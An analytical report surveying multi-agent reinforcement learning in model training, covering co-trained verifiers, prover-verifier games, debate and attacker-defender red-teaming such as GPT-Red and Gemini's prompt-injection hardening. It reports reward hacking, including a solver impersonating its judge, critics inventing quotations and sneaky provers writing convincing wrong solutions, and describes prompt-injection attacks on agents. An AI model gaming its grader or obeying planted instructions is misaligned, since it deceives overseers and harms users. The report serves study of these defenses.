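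It does include a judge that learns. For tasks that a program can't check, the model being trained also grades the answers, and RL improves its grading along with its other abilities. This judge counts as part of the scoring rule because it acts only after the answer is complete. The discussion of critics and verifiers returns to this borderline case.

Training software can sometimes support more agents than a developer describes using. The Chinese company MiniMax built an RL system called Forge, which can run "arbitrary agent implementations", according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Forge treats everything outside the trained model's own text generation as the environment, so it could accommodate a simulated user or a frozen subagent without changing its basic design. If an agent program launched several copies of the trained model, Forge could perhaps record all of their work for training,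 which would amount to co-training with shared weights. This is an inference from the design and doesn't show that MiniMax trained with such a program.

Several common phrases in these reports suggest more interaction between models than they describe. In *GLM-5* (2026), the developer Zhipu describes RL on "diverse, long-horizon interactions", but these could be between a single agent and a code repository. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions an environment for competitive programming, which means problems like those in programming contests, not necessarily models competing with each other. DeepSeek's training for V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes at once, but a sandbox is an isolated workspace for running code, and each rollout can involve just one model working alone.

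NVIDIA describes several environments used for ordinary agent training. In the software environment in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model works on a code repository inside a container and receives a reward of 1 or 0 based on the repository's tests. In the newer finance environment, the model has tools to search company filings, read documents, retrieve evidence and submit a sourced answer. Both involve many steps and a changing situation, but neither description includes another agent.

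### The audit

Three recent models lack a full technical report that could settle these questions. *ProgAgent* (2026), an October paper on tool use, cites a technical report for Alibaba's Qwen3 but only a blog post for its successor, Qwen3.5. No report on post-training is known for Mistral's Large 4 or Amazon's Ergo. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the model's size as 1.1 trillion parameters and says that Amazon used its own Trainium chips in post-training, but doesn't say which tasks that training used.

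In the table, "not mentioned" means that a developer's account of how it built and scored its training tasks does not mention the technique. "Not assessed" means that this report makes no claim either way.

| Report or model | Simulated users | Model-written tasks or tools | Subagents | Games | Other learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Present, frozen counterpart | Present | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
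| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Present in testing, not mentioned in training | Present, no reward for the writer mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Co-trained judge, which acts only after the rollout |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Not mentioned | Present, writer trained | Not assessed | Not mentioned | Possible co-training of task-writer and solver |
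| *SWE-Universe* (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| *GLM-5* | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Not assessed | Not assessed | Software could support them, use not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Dialogue present, source of user's turns unclear | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
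| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Qwen3.5, Mistral Large 4, Amazon Ergo | No report | No report | No report | No report | No report |

Only the three DeepSeek reports provide a reasonable basis for a count, and none of them clearly describes co-training between acting models or a reward that one model gains at another's expense. The count is zero out of three, but it would rise to one if DeepSeek rewarded V4.1-Flash's task-writer according to the current solver's failures. Kimi K2 adds a clear case of simulated users but not of co-training. The Zhipu, MiniMax and NVIDIA reports shouldn't be counted as negative cases, so the sample is too small to estimate a percentage for open-weight developers in general.

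### From open-weight models to closed ones

These reports are still useful for thinking about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They show that simulated users and model-written tasks were practical at production scale, and the V4.1-Flash report shows the same for training the model that writes the tasks. Closed developers can read these reports too, and a company with more computing power could easily try any of the methods. Using a frozen model to play the customer, or filtering a set of tasks, requires no new kind of RL.

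The reports can't show what closed developers chose. A company with a popular product has more real conversations to learn from, so it may have less need for simulated users, or may use those conversations to build better ones. DeepSeek built V3.2's agent tasks without real user interactions, but within a year it was drawing partly on employees' and partners' daily work for V4.1-Flash's. Budgets may also differ. DeepSeek reports that it spent more than 10% as much on V3.2's RL as on its pretraining, but that figure covers all RL and doesn't indicate what other companies spend.

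The performance of these models is better evidence about which training methods are necessary than about which ones closed developers use. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on several standard agent tests, though not on agent tasks that require expert scientific knowledge. It reached that level with no disclosed training in games, negotiation or direct competition against another model. Strong results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a closed developer used such training.

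## Critics, verifiers and debaters as training partners

A model that only grades finished answers is part of the scoring rule, but a grader that is also learning is harder to separate from a training partner. The grader learns from the solver's mistakes, and the solver learns from what the grader misses. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that self-play found a use in methods of this kind.

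### From a fixed judge to one that learns

Suppose one model writes proofs and a second model grades them. In the simplest arrangement the grader never changes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a fixed reward model keeps the target still while the policy moves. (The same work uses "critic" in an older sense, for a network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That network learns alongside the policy, but it doesn't decide the reward. Here a critic is a model that judges or criticizes another model's work.)

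A solver trained against a fixed judge gets thousands of attempts to find the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in RL from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to see when the judge was wrong. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

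In a blog post on the same experiments, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find that source's flaws, however intelligent it is, unless something else in the training prevents it.

A developer can include the judge in the rollout without training it further. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a verifier that is trained beforehand and then frozen, which makes it a counterpart much like a simulated user. The verifier comments on each draft, and the generator revises the draft over several turns. The reward depends on whether the last draft matches the known answer. The generator's first drafts also improved, even with no verifier present, although it could have relied on the comments to fix careless ones.

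A frozen verifier falls behind as the solver improves. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose during training, and results on all five benchmarks were worse than when both models kept learning. In *V₁* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to check solutions as well as write them, and practice on solutions it had just written worked better than practice on solutions collected before training began. A verifier apparently needs to be trained on the mistakes the solver is currently making. Developers can do this by retraining the verifier between rounds, so that each model stays fixed while the other trains, or by updating both throughout.

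### OpenAI's prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an OpenAI team (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retrained its judge between rounds. The team wanted solutions that people could check. When it trained a GPT-4-family model only to answer grade-school mathematics problems correctly, the model became accurate but hard to follow. It solved each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution, became slower and made more mistakes.

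Kirchner and colleagues set two conditions for a solution method that others can check. The prover must give correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier must reject every wrong solution that any similar prover could write (soundness). They prove that, for idealized players, meeting both conditions is equivalent to reaching an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds. Because soundness concerns the worst case, the game needs a player that tries to get wrong solutions accepted.

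One model plays two provers, and its prompt assigns it a role at random. The "helpful" prover should write a correct solution and the "sneaky" prover a wrong one, both convincing. The verifier is a separate, much smaller model. In the main experiment, its pretraining used about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier studies solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. It learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
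2. The verifier is now fixed, and RL trains the prover against it.

Both models then go back to their original weights. Only the collection of solutions carries over, so the next verifier trains on solutions that include the latest tricks.

The prover's reward is based on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score for that problem and role. A solution that scores at or below the average earns −1 in either role. A solution that scores above it earns +V′ if it suits the role, meaning that it is correct for the helpful prover or wrong for the sneaky one, and −V′ otherwise. A different rule, which gave the verifier's score only to solutions that suited their role, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it let the two provers develop distinct styles, which a verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics.

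Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it was much more accurate than the original model and as easy to check, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

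The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers to attack it. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack of up to 8,000 steps, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a model so similar to it. Poor tuning may also explain this, but developers who use one model as both solver and judge may face the same problem.

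### Two copies argue before a judge

In debate, two solvers compete against each other, and the judge usually stays fixed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognize it once the opposing solver pointed it out.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story the debaters quoted. Each copy gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second after reading both openings. The judge then stated how likely each answer was to be correct.

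To train the debaters, Arnesen and colleagues sampled two versions of each speech, played out the rest of the debate from both, and used the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's side as the reward. They then used a modified form of DPO to make the better speech more probable. The original model, which had only imitated earlier debates, won 31% of its debates against other versions of the model, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters received no reward for accuracy. The researchers also trained a "consultant" that argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. It also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate.

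The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Although only debaters could answer each other, judgments were just 2 points more accurate after a debate than after reading two consultants together. Debates with a single round of speeches, and so no rebuttals, produced equally accurate judgments. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides. Competition may still have improved what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the original model. Its persuasiveness also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultant's, which suggests that the consultant had learned more tricks specific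 to one judge.

Kenton and colleagues used debate to counter the reward hacking described above. A solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favor the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The rewards always add up to one, so the two roles are fully competitive, and the same weights are trained for both. This is multi-agent training in the strict sense, on a model comparable to a commercial one.

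The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that, after the peak, accuracy held up with debate and fell without it. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't simply stop training then.

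The critic had to keep learning, because frozen critics did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. Moonshot, by contrast, had good results with frozen subagents in Kimi K2.5. The difference makes sense because a critic, unlike a subagent, has to find faults in the work of a model that is learning to avoid its criticism.

But the critic often learned undesirable behavior. Without a length limit, it soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. It still objected to trivial ambiguities, and it invented quotations when the judge was weakened. One version of its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction because the critic received more reward when the judge rejected them. The same pressure could also help, as when a solver prompted to give wrong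 answers learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. But they also describe its tricks as hacking the judge, and worry that a word limit suppresses useful criticism. Because the critic and solver share weights, a developer would also need to check whether the critic's habits appear in the solver.

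Other results from 2026 are mixed. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and others on easier mathematics, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, though success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

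Whether debate helps also depends on the type of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human judges with weaker AI judges and finds that only the humans benefit. This is a problem for training, because people are too slow and expensive to judge every rollout. Kenton and colleagues did help a weak AI judge somewhat by letting the solver reply to the critic, which kept the judge's verdicts more accurate for longer.

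### Judges that learn in released models

Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a judge that learns during RL. K2 grades its own essays because no program can score them. According to the *Kimi K2* report, the model writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as critic, comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of task. Self-rewarding models also graded themselves, but Moonshot connects the grading to tasks with checkable answers.

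If K2 writes two programs and only one passes its tests, the critic can learn to prefer that one. Moonshot continuously updates the critic on K2's latest attempts at such tasks, expecting better judgment of code and mathematics to carry over to essays and advice. That is plausible, but showing how much the updates help would require a comparison with a frozen critic.

DeepSeek went further in a specialized model for mathematical proofs. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out, a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final number to check. They began by training a verifier, which lists a proof's faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was

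1 − |its score − the expert's score|

The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score but justify it with faults that did not exist. The team trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these ratings and the verifier was trained to raise them, so some of the increase is to be expected.

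The proof generator writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Provided the format is right, its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of its self-assessment. The following cases use illustrative values:

| Proof and self-assessment | s | s′ | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof, called sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
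| Small gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Small gap, denied | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, denied | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Fatal error that every check misses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A generator that can't fix an error in its proof gets a higher reward by reporting the error, as long as the verifier would detect it. If no check catches the error, the flawed proof gets the same reward as a correct one.

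In each iteration, DeepSeek trained the verifier first, then trained the generator starting from the verifier's weights. The next verifier started from a model that combined the skills of writing and verifying proofs. As the generator improved, it produced proofs that were hard for the verifier to assess, and DeepSeek used these to train the next verifier.

At first, people labeled the new proofs with AI assistance. In the last two iterations, a fully automated process replaced them. It checked each proof many times and had the meta-verifier review any reported faults. A proof received the lowest reported score if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses behind that score, and a score of 1 if no check found a real fault. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But a flawed proof would enter the training data labeled as correct if every check missed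 the mistake.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results, it kept a pool of proofs for each problem, ran 64 checks on each proof and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The scores are strong evidence that the generator and verifier worked well together, but they don't show how much of the success came from training the two in turns and how much came from the extensive search.

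In DeepSeek's flagship, the model that solves problems also learns to judge attempts, replacing conventional reward models, which output a single number. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model grades attempts against rubrics, and this required only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek does not describe any reward that increases for the judge when the solver's reward decreases.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company also used more computation for a grader that compares groups of attempts at long tasks, which made the rewards more accurate and favored shorter solutions. This isn't evidence of co-training, because a grader can use more computation without learning anything.

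### Is the critic a rival?

A good objection to calling all this self-play is that a verifier rewarded for accuracy doesn't gain by making the solver fail. If the solver produces a correct proof, both do best when the verifier accepts it. The table compares the verifier's rewards with those of a critic in a debate, where 1 is a full reward.

| Outcome | Solver | Verifier rewarded for accuracy | Critic in a debate |
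|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution accepted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct solution rejected | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong solution accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong solution rejected | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The debate critic's reward is the opposite of the solver's in every row. The verifier's reward matches the solver's in the first two rows, where the verifier behaves more like an examiner than an opponent.

But in the other two rows, where the solver can't find a correct solution, it gains exactly when the verifier makes a mistake. RL reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so it pushes the solver toward solutions that fool the verifier, even if no prompt mentions deception. Wrong solutions that the verifier accepts can then be used to train a better verifier. OpenAI created this conflict deliberately by adding a sneaky prover, while in DeepSeekMath-V2 it arises from the scoring. The conflict matters more on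 harder tasks. If the solver can handle 90% of its problems, its incentives conflict with the verifier's on only the remaining 10%, but on very hard problems they may conflict most of the time.

The reply is right about the solver, but only the solver is competing. A verifier rewarded for accuracy gains nothing from rejecting good work, so its training doesn't encourage it to bluff as the debate critic does. That training also requires reliable labels, which K2's critic has for code and mathematics but not for essays. If K2 writes an essay that fools its critic, training on checkable tasks will correct the critic only if the mistake resembles one it makes on those tasks.

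Smaller experiments range from full opposition between the training partners to cooperation. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to tell reference answers from the generator's, and the generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference. Li and colleagues found that SPIN implicitly does the same kind of adversarial imitation, but without a separate judge. The judge is trained to identify the generator's answers as non-reference even when they are good, so the two remain opposed.

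Some training partners cooperate. One of the rewards in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a critic 1 if its advice leads to a better revision, 0.5 if the revision is about as good, and 0 if it is worse. The solver and verifier in *CoVerRL* (2026) also help each other. The verifier learns from the solver's majority votes, then filters out answers on which the solver is consistently wrong. Such consistent errors were a weakness of R-Zero.

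In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model writes research reports and chooses the criteria for scoring them. As evaluator, it earns part of its reward when reports on the same question reach similar conclusions. Such agreement isn't always a good sign, because reports that all make the same mistake would also satisfy that part of the reward.

| System | Does the judge or critic learn? | Incentives | Status |
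|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier games | Verifier, between rounds | Opposed for the sneaky prover, largely shared for the helpful one | OpenAI experiment |
| Debate by Arnesen and colleagues | Both debaters, but not the judge | Opposed | University experiment |
| Debate by Kenton and colleagues | Critic, but not the judge | Opposed | Google DeepMind experiment |
| Kimi K2 | Critic, throughout RL | No opposed reward described, but the solver can gain by fooling it | Released model |
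| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Verifier, between rounds | Opposed only when the proof is flawed | Released model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Judge, jointly with the solver | No opposed reward described | Released model |

Sutskever's claim therefore holds better for research than for products. The three released models have judges that learn, but none has a critic that is rewarded when the solver fails on correct work. K2 and V4 also use the same model to solve and to judge, which raises the problem OpenAI found with a verifier too similar to its prover.

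Fully competitive training has come closer to use in closed models than in released open ones. OpenAI ran its games on GPT-4-family models, and Google DeepMind ran its debates on a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so both companies have had working versions of this training. Neither experiment is evidence that a GPT or Gemini product was trained this way. Google DeepMind's researchers expect AI judges to supply more of the reward in frontier training, which would give developers a stronger reason to train a critic as well. They would have to weigh that against the extra compute, since half of each batch in the debate experiment went to training a critic that the finished product doesn't need.

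## Attacker and defender models in safety training

In security work, developers already build extra models that customers never use. These models serve only to make another model misbehave, and developers use the resulting failures to train the products they sell.

There are two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to provide help that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Developers call deliberate attempts to cause these failures red-teaming and report the share that work as the attack success rate.

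### In rounds or in one run

In the basic loop, an attacking model proposes inputs to a target model and receives a reward when the target misbehaves. The developer collects the successful attacks and trains the target to handle them correctly. The attacker then attacks the improved target, and the loop begins again.

An attacker and its target can be co-trained in turns, as in OpenAI's prover-verifier games. This is slow because each model trains against a frozen opponent. Suppose attacks fall into two families, and the target fails against 20% of family A and 60% of family B. An attacker trained for long enough against this frozen target will use only B. The developer retrains the target on B, and failures there drop to 5%. The next attacker will use only A, because the first round of retraining hardly changed the target's failure rate on A. If the developer then trains on A alone, the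 weakness to B may return, so it makes sense to keep old attacks in the training data.

If a single run updates both models, the attacker starts shifting toward A as soon as B no longer gets a higher reward, and the target trains against both families in the same run. The alternating method gets closer to this as its rounds get shorter, and the two are almost identical when each round is one update. If rounds last two months, the target could go that long without any training against A.

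An attacker can also change its attacks without updating its weights. For example, a program built on a frozen model can search for new weaknesses in each version of the target. Only the target learns in that case, so the training is multi-agent only in the loose sense.

### Google DeepMind's attackers search

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used automated attacks to harden Gemini 2.5. The researchers gave the model tools for handling email and calendars, put private data in the conversation, and planted text meant to make the model leak the data. Automated attackers proposed a text, measured how close the target came to leaking the data, and revised the text. The paper does not describe training the attackers' weights. Finding a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than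 $10.

The team turned successful attacks into training data. To get examples of good behavior, it ran the model with an explicit warning about private data, then kept the responses in which the model ignored the planted text and did what the user asked. The team trained Gemini 2.5 to imitate these responses and also applied RL.

Across six combinations of attacker and task, the average attack success rate fell from 89% against Gemini 2.0 to 42% against Gemini 2.5. The team had kept the calendar tools out of the training data to see whether the defense would carry over, and on calendar tasks the strongest attacker still succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%. Adding the warning to the trained model cut that figure to 6.2%, so training was only part of the defense.

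Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. A model can learn to resist a fixed collection of attacks and still be vulnerable to others, which is the best argument for training against an opponent that adapts.

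Google DeepMind has run these tests on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The published results cover one round of retraining, and the team planned to continue.

### OpenAI trains the attacker too

OpenAI had trained an attacker with RL by 2024. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a common problem with automated attackers, which tend to produce varied attacks or effective ones but rarely both.

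A year later, OpenAI was using such an attacker to protect a product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained with RL to attack the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. Before committing to an attack, the model can try it on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still work. By December 2025, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users.

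This is a clear case of a deployed model trained on attacks found by a learning attacker. OpenAI calls the process continuous but gives no schedule. It also doesn't report success rates before and after the training, so we can't tell how much the training helped.

### What updating both sides adds

The best public comparison of the two methods comes from a university experiment. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and RL updates both roles throughout. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender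 refused.

The main rewards are fully competitive. If each part of the score is worth one point, they look like this:

| Request | Defender's response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

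The last two rows discourage the defender from refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles earn a bonus for using the right format.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the game, a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. A plain refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores below 0. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium it must average at least 0. If any prompt led it to score below 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee is limited because "safe" means safe according to the scoring model, and a real training run may not reach equilibrium. A model that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee.

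The experiments covered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On one set of adversarial requests, the 14-billion-parameter model originally gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 51%, and self-play lowered it to 37%. On another set, the two methods did equally well, with harmful answers between 10% and 11% of the time. An outside attacker using several turns still succeeded in 66% of attempts against the self-play model, down from 76%.

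Co-training had a larger effect on the variety of attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks in self-play. The basic self-play version took 44–48% longer to train than the version with fixed attacks. The extra training time alone would not stop a frontier developer from using the method.

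### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since done this at a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained alongside a group of defenders. The training run used roughly as much computation as the RL post-training of a recent production GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

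Each rollout begins with an ordinary agent task, such as web research or work on a code repository. The system chooses a defender, a harmful goal, and one place where the attacker, GPT-Red, may insert text, usually a tool's output. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender and chooses one to submit. The system discards the practice attempts, checks that the final attack obeys the rules, and lets the defender continue its task. RL then updates both models.

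In tasks with prompt injections hidden in outside material, the attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one only if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. If the defender resists the attack but fails the task, neither earns a reward, so the rewards aren't purely competitive. They are closer to purely competitive in the jailbreak tasks, where the attacker tries to raise a harmfulness score that the defender tries to lower.

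Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the two were not simply cycling through the same strategies. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker was also learning than when they faced a frozen attacker, even one that could test its attacks first. An attacker facing only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker facing several learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

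The released model, GPT-5.6, was trained differently from these defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training after GPT-Red had finished its own, so GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a model that was no longer learning. Neither account indicates that the defenders from the self-play run became GPT-5.6.

Attackers and production models have also adapted to each other in a slower loop, over successive releases. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors to train each production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5, which had learned from those earlier attacks.

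### Did the products become harder to attack?

In OpenAI's own recreation of a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of this advantage came from being able to try attacks on the target first, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 also did much better with that access. Under similar conditions, also in OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red's attempts succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks in one difficult class, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities.

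However, GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so an outside test is a better check. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results that Anthropic published for several companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded almost as often against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version (20.0%), as against GPT-5.5 (20.8%).

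The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If the 15 attempts were independent, a 20% chance of at least one success would mean a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt, which is compatible with OpenAI's figure of less than 4%. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. Still, the lack of progress between the two versions suggests that much of what GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red was specific to GPT-Red's attacks. A fairer test would compare GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without those attacks, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

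The most robust model in that test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has disclosed much less about its training. In its account of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it places injections in simulated web pages during RL and rewards Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply. It doesn't say who or what writes the injections, how often it renews them, or whether they come from an attacker that learns. An Anthropic help page still gave the same general description in July 2026.

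For testing, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tries and combines known methods. It had 100 attempts in each environment. Its success rate was 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5, which fell to 1.4% with additional safeguards. Anthropic also said that human researchers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, so GPT-Red's higher success rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim.

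Such figures depend heavily on the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Months earlier, according to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards.

Anthropic's results make it harder to infer a model's training method from its robustness. Anthropic may have an undisclosed learning attacker, or it may have reached a failure rate one-tenth of GPT-5.6's using well-chosen injections and no co-training.

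### How large a part of training is this?

| Deployed model | Does the attacker learn? | Does the model train on its finds? | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | No, it searches | Yes | One round described |
| ChatGPT Atlas agent | Yes | Yes | Repeatedly, no schedule given |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes, alongside other defenders | Yes | At each release since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None described | Source of injections unknown | Unknown |

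OpenAI's training of GPT-Red is the clearest case of a frontier developer using strict multi-agent training on a large scale. But the computation used to train GPT-Red is not part of GPT-5.6's own training, and the share of GPT-5.6's tasks that contained GPT-Red's attacks is unknown. Suppose that each model's RL run used 100 units of computation, and that tasks containing GPT-Red's attacks used 2 of GPT-5.6's units. Attack and defense would then account for 51% of the two runs' combined computation but only 2% of GPT-5.6's. The 51% would be an overestimate, because GPT-Red's run also included ordinary tasks to preserve its general abilities.

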